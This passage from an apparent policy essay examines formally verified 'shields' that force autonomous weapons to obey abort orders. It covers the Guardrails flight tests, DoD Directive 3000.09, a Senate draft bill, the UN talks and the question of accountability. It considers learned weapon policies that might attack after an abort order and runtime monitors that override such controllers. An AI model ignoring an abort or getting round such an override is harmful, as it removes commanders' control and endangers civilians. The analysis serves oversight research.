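| Intervention | Blocks or replaces an action | Gradually mixes in the backup manoeuvre |

Using a single backup manoeuvre makes the calculation fast enough to run in flight on a model with eight continuous quantities, which would be very hard to convert into a table. It also makes the method cautious, because a state counts as unsafe if the chosen turn would fail, even if a different turn would work.

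Mixing commands is impossible for weapon release, which either happens or does not. It suits steering better, but in the altitude test the pilot always kept some control. That is sensible when the pilot is a person whose judgement may be better than the software's. There is little reason to leave any control to a policy trained to attack when a commander has just called off the attack.

The limits in the tests were also known before take-off, so Guardrails could keep the aircraft clear of them from the beginning. An abort order comes from outside mid-flight, when the weapon may already have passed its commit point. The tests also did not include a learned policy. The VISTA can fly under the control of an AI pilot, but a person was flying in all the Guardrails tests. The tests make it more credible that a small safety program can override a determined controller on a fast aircraft, but they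 provide no evidence about orders, radio links or weapon release.

A designer could combine the two methods. The latch would record whether an abort order is in force, and a filter like Guardrails would then steer the weapon away, using the turn as its backup manoeuvre. Nobody has reported testing this combination.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), under the directive a weapon should complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

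This is easy to write as a latch:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{outside} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{release}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{input})\big),$$

where *outside* becomes true when the weapon can no longer keep within its limits, and *input* when an operator approves continuing. The trigger is a clock and a position estimate instead of a message, so the rule works even when an opponent jams the radio. But the clause does not by itself require that a commander be able to stop an attack that is going according to plan. The directive also has requirements for human-machine interfaces and controls, and an abort command would belong there.

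According to an official summary of the directive by the US Department of Defense, a weapon must also have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". For an abort shield, that should mean tests with a degraded link and with orders that arrive close to the commit point, because a proof alone would not meet the requirement.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That deadline had passed by the end of September, but news coverage up to early December shows no new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

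The same report describes a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revised text anticipates a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the military does make this change, abort orders will become far more important, because a person who now prevents an attack by not starting it would instead have to notice the mistake, send the order before the commit point, and rely on the weapon to obey.

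Congress may write some of these requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central repository for failures and near misses, which might well include weapon releases blocked under an abort order.

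The draft bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against opponents who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make thorough tests less likely. Congress had not finalized the bill when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* appeared in the autumn of 2026.

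### The UN talks

International rules are further from adoption. A group of government experts has been negotiating a draft under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would have states restrict a weapon's types of targets, its duration and area of operation, and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.

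Most of these limits suit a shield well. The exception is a limit on target types, which depends on perception. A rule of at most $N$ engagements needs an automaton with $N + 2$ states, one for each count from 0 to $N$ and one for a breach. A limit on duration needs a clock, and a limit on area needs a position estimate with a margin for error. None of these three limits depends on receiving a message, so they usefully complement abort orders for a weapon that may lose contact.

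The United States has resisted the term "human control". At the March 2026 session, its delegation instead proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The wording matters in practice because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and be unable to stop the weapon afterwards, whereas control would normally include the power to call it back.

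In November 2026 the talks ended without binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Decisions need consensus, so any country can block one. For at least the next two years, therefore, military policy and national law will determine whether a weapon must be able to obey an abort order.

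### Accountability or false assurance

Supporters of a proved enforcement layer can argue that it makes responsibility easier to trace. A neural network has no readable rule, so it is hard to establish why a weapon carried out an unlawful attack. A shield has a written rule that somebody approved, a model that somebody built and a log of what it blocked. If a weapon attacks after headquarters has sent an abort order, investigators can use the log to narrow down the cause.

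| What the log shows | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| No order arrived | The radio link, or the rule for lost contact |
| The order arrived after the commit point | The timing of the order, or delay on the link |
| The order arrived in time, and the shield allowed the attack | The rule, the model or the labels |
| The order arrived in time, and the shield blocked the attack | The release mechanism, or another command path |

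Campaigners have asked for something close to this. An earlier UN draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticises the removal of this passage and asks for it to be restored.

But locating a technical fault in a log does not settle who should answer for a death. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. A shield's log cannot show why the policy chose a target. The shield also spreads responsibility over more people, since the drafter, the modeller and the maker of the radio can each blame another.

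False assurance is a more serious worry. A commander who hears that a shield is "formally verified" may send the weapon into places where the model's assumptions fail, or rely on a no-engage order for ambulances that depends on an unreliable classifier. A government could also mislead the public by citing an abort function that works perfectly as proof that people remain in control, when a typical attack is over before an operator can notice a mistake and respond.

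The argument for accountability is convincing only on the questions of whether an order arrived, when it arrived, and what the shield did about it. A weapon with a shield and a good log is clearly better on those questions than one without. The critics are right that the shield offers almost no accountability for the choice of target.

Whether false assurance outweighs this benefit depends largely on how militaries describe and use the shield. Saying only that "this weapon obeys abort orders" invites misplaced trust. Militaries could reduce the danger by also stating the assumptions, namely the last moment at which an order can work, the longest delay on the link and the conditions that the model covers. They should also report the share of simulated attacks in which trained operators sent the order in time. If that share is low, the operators do not have effective control over the weapon,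 however sound the proof is.
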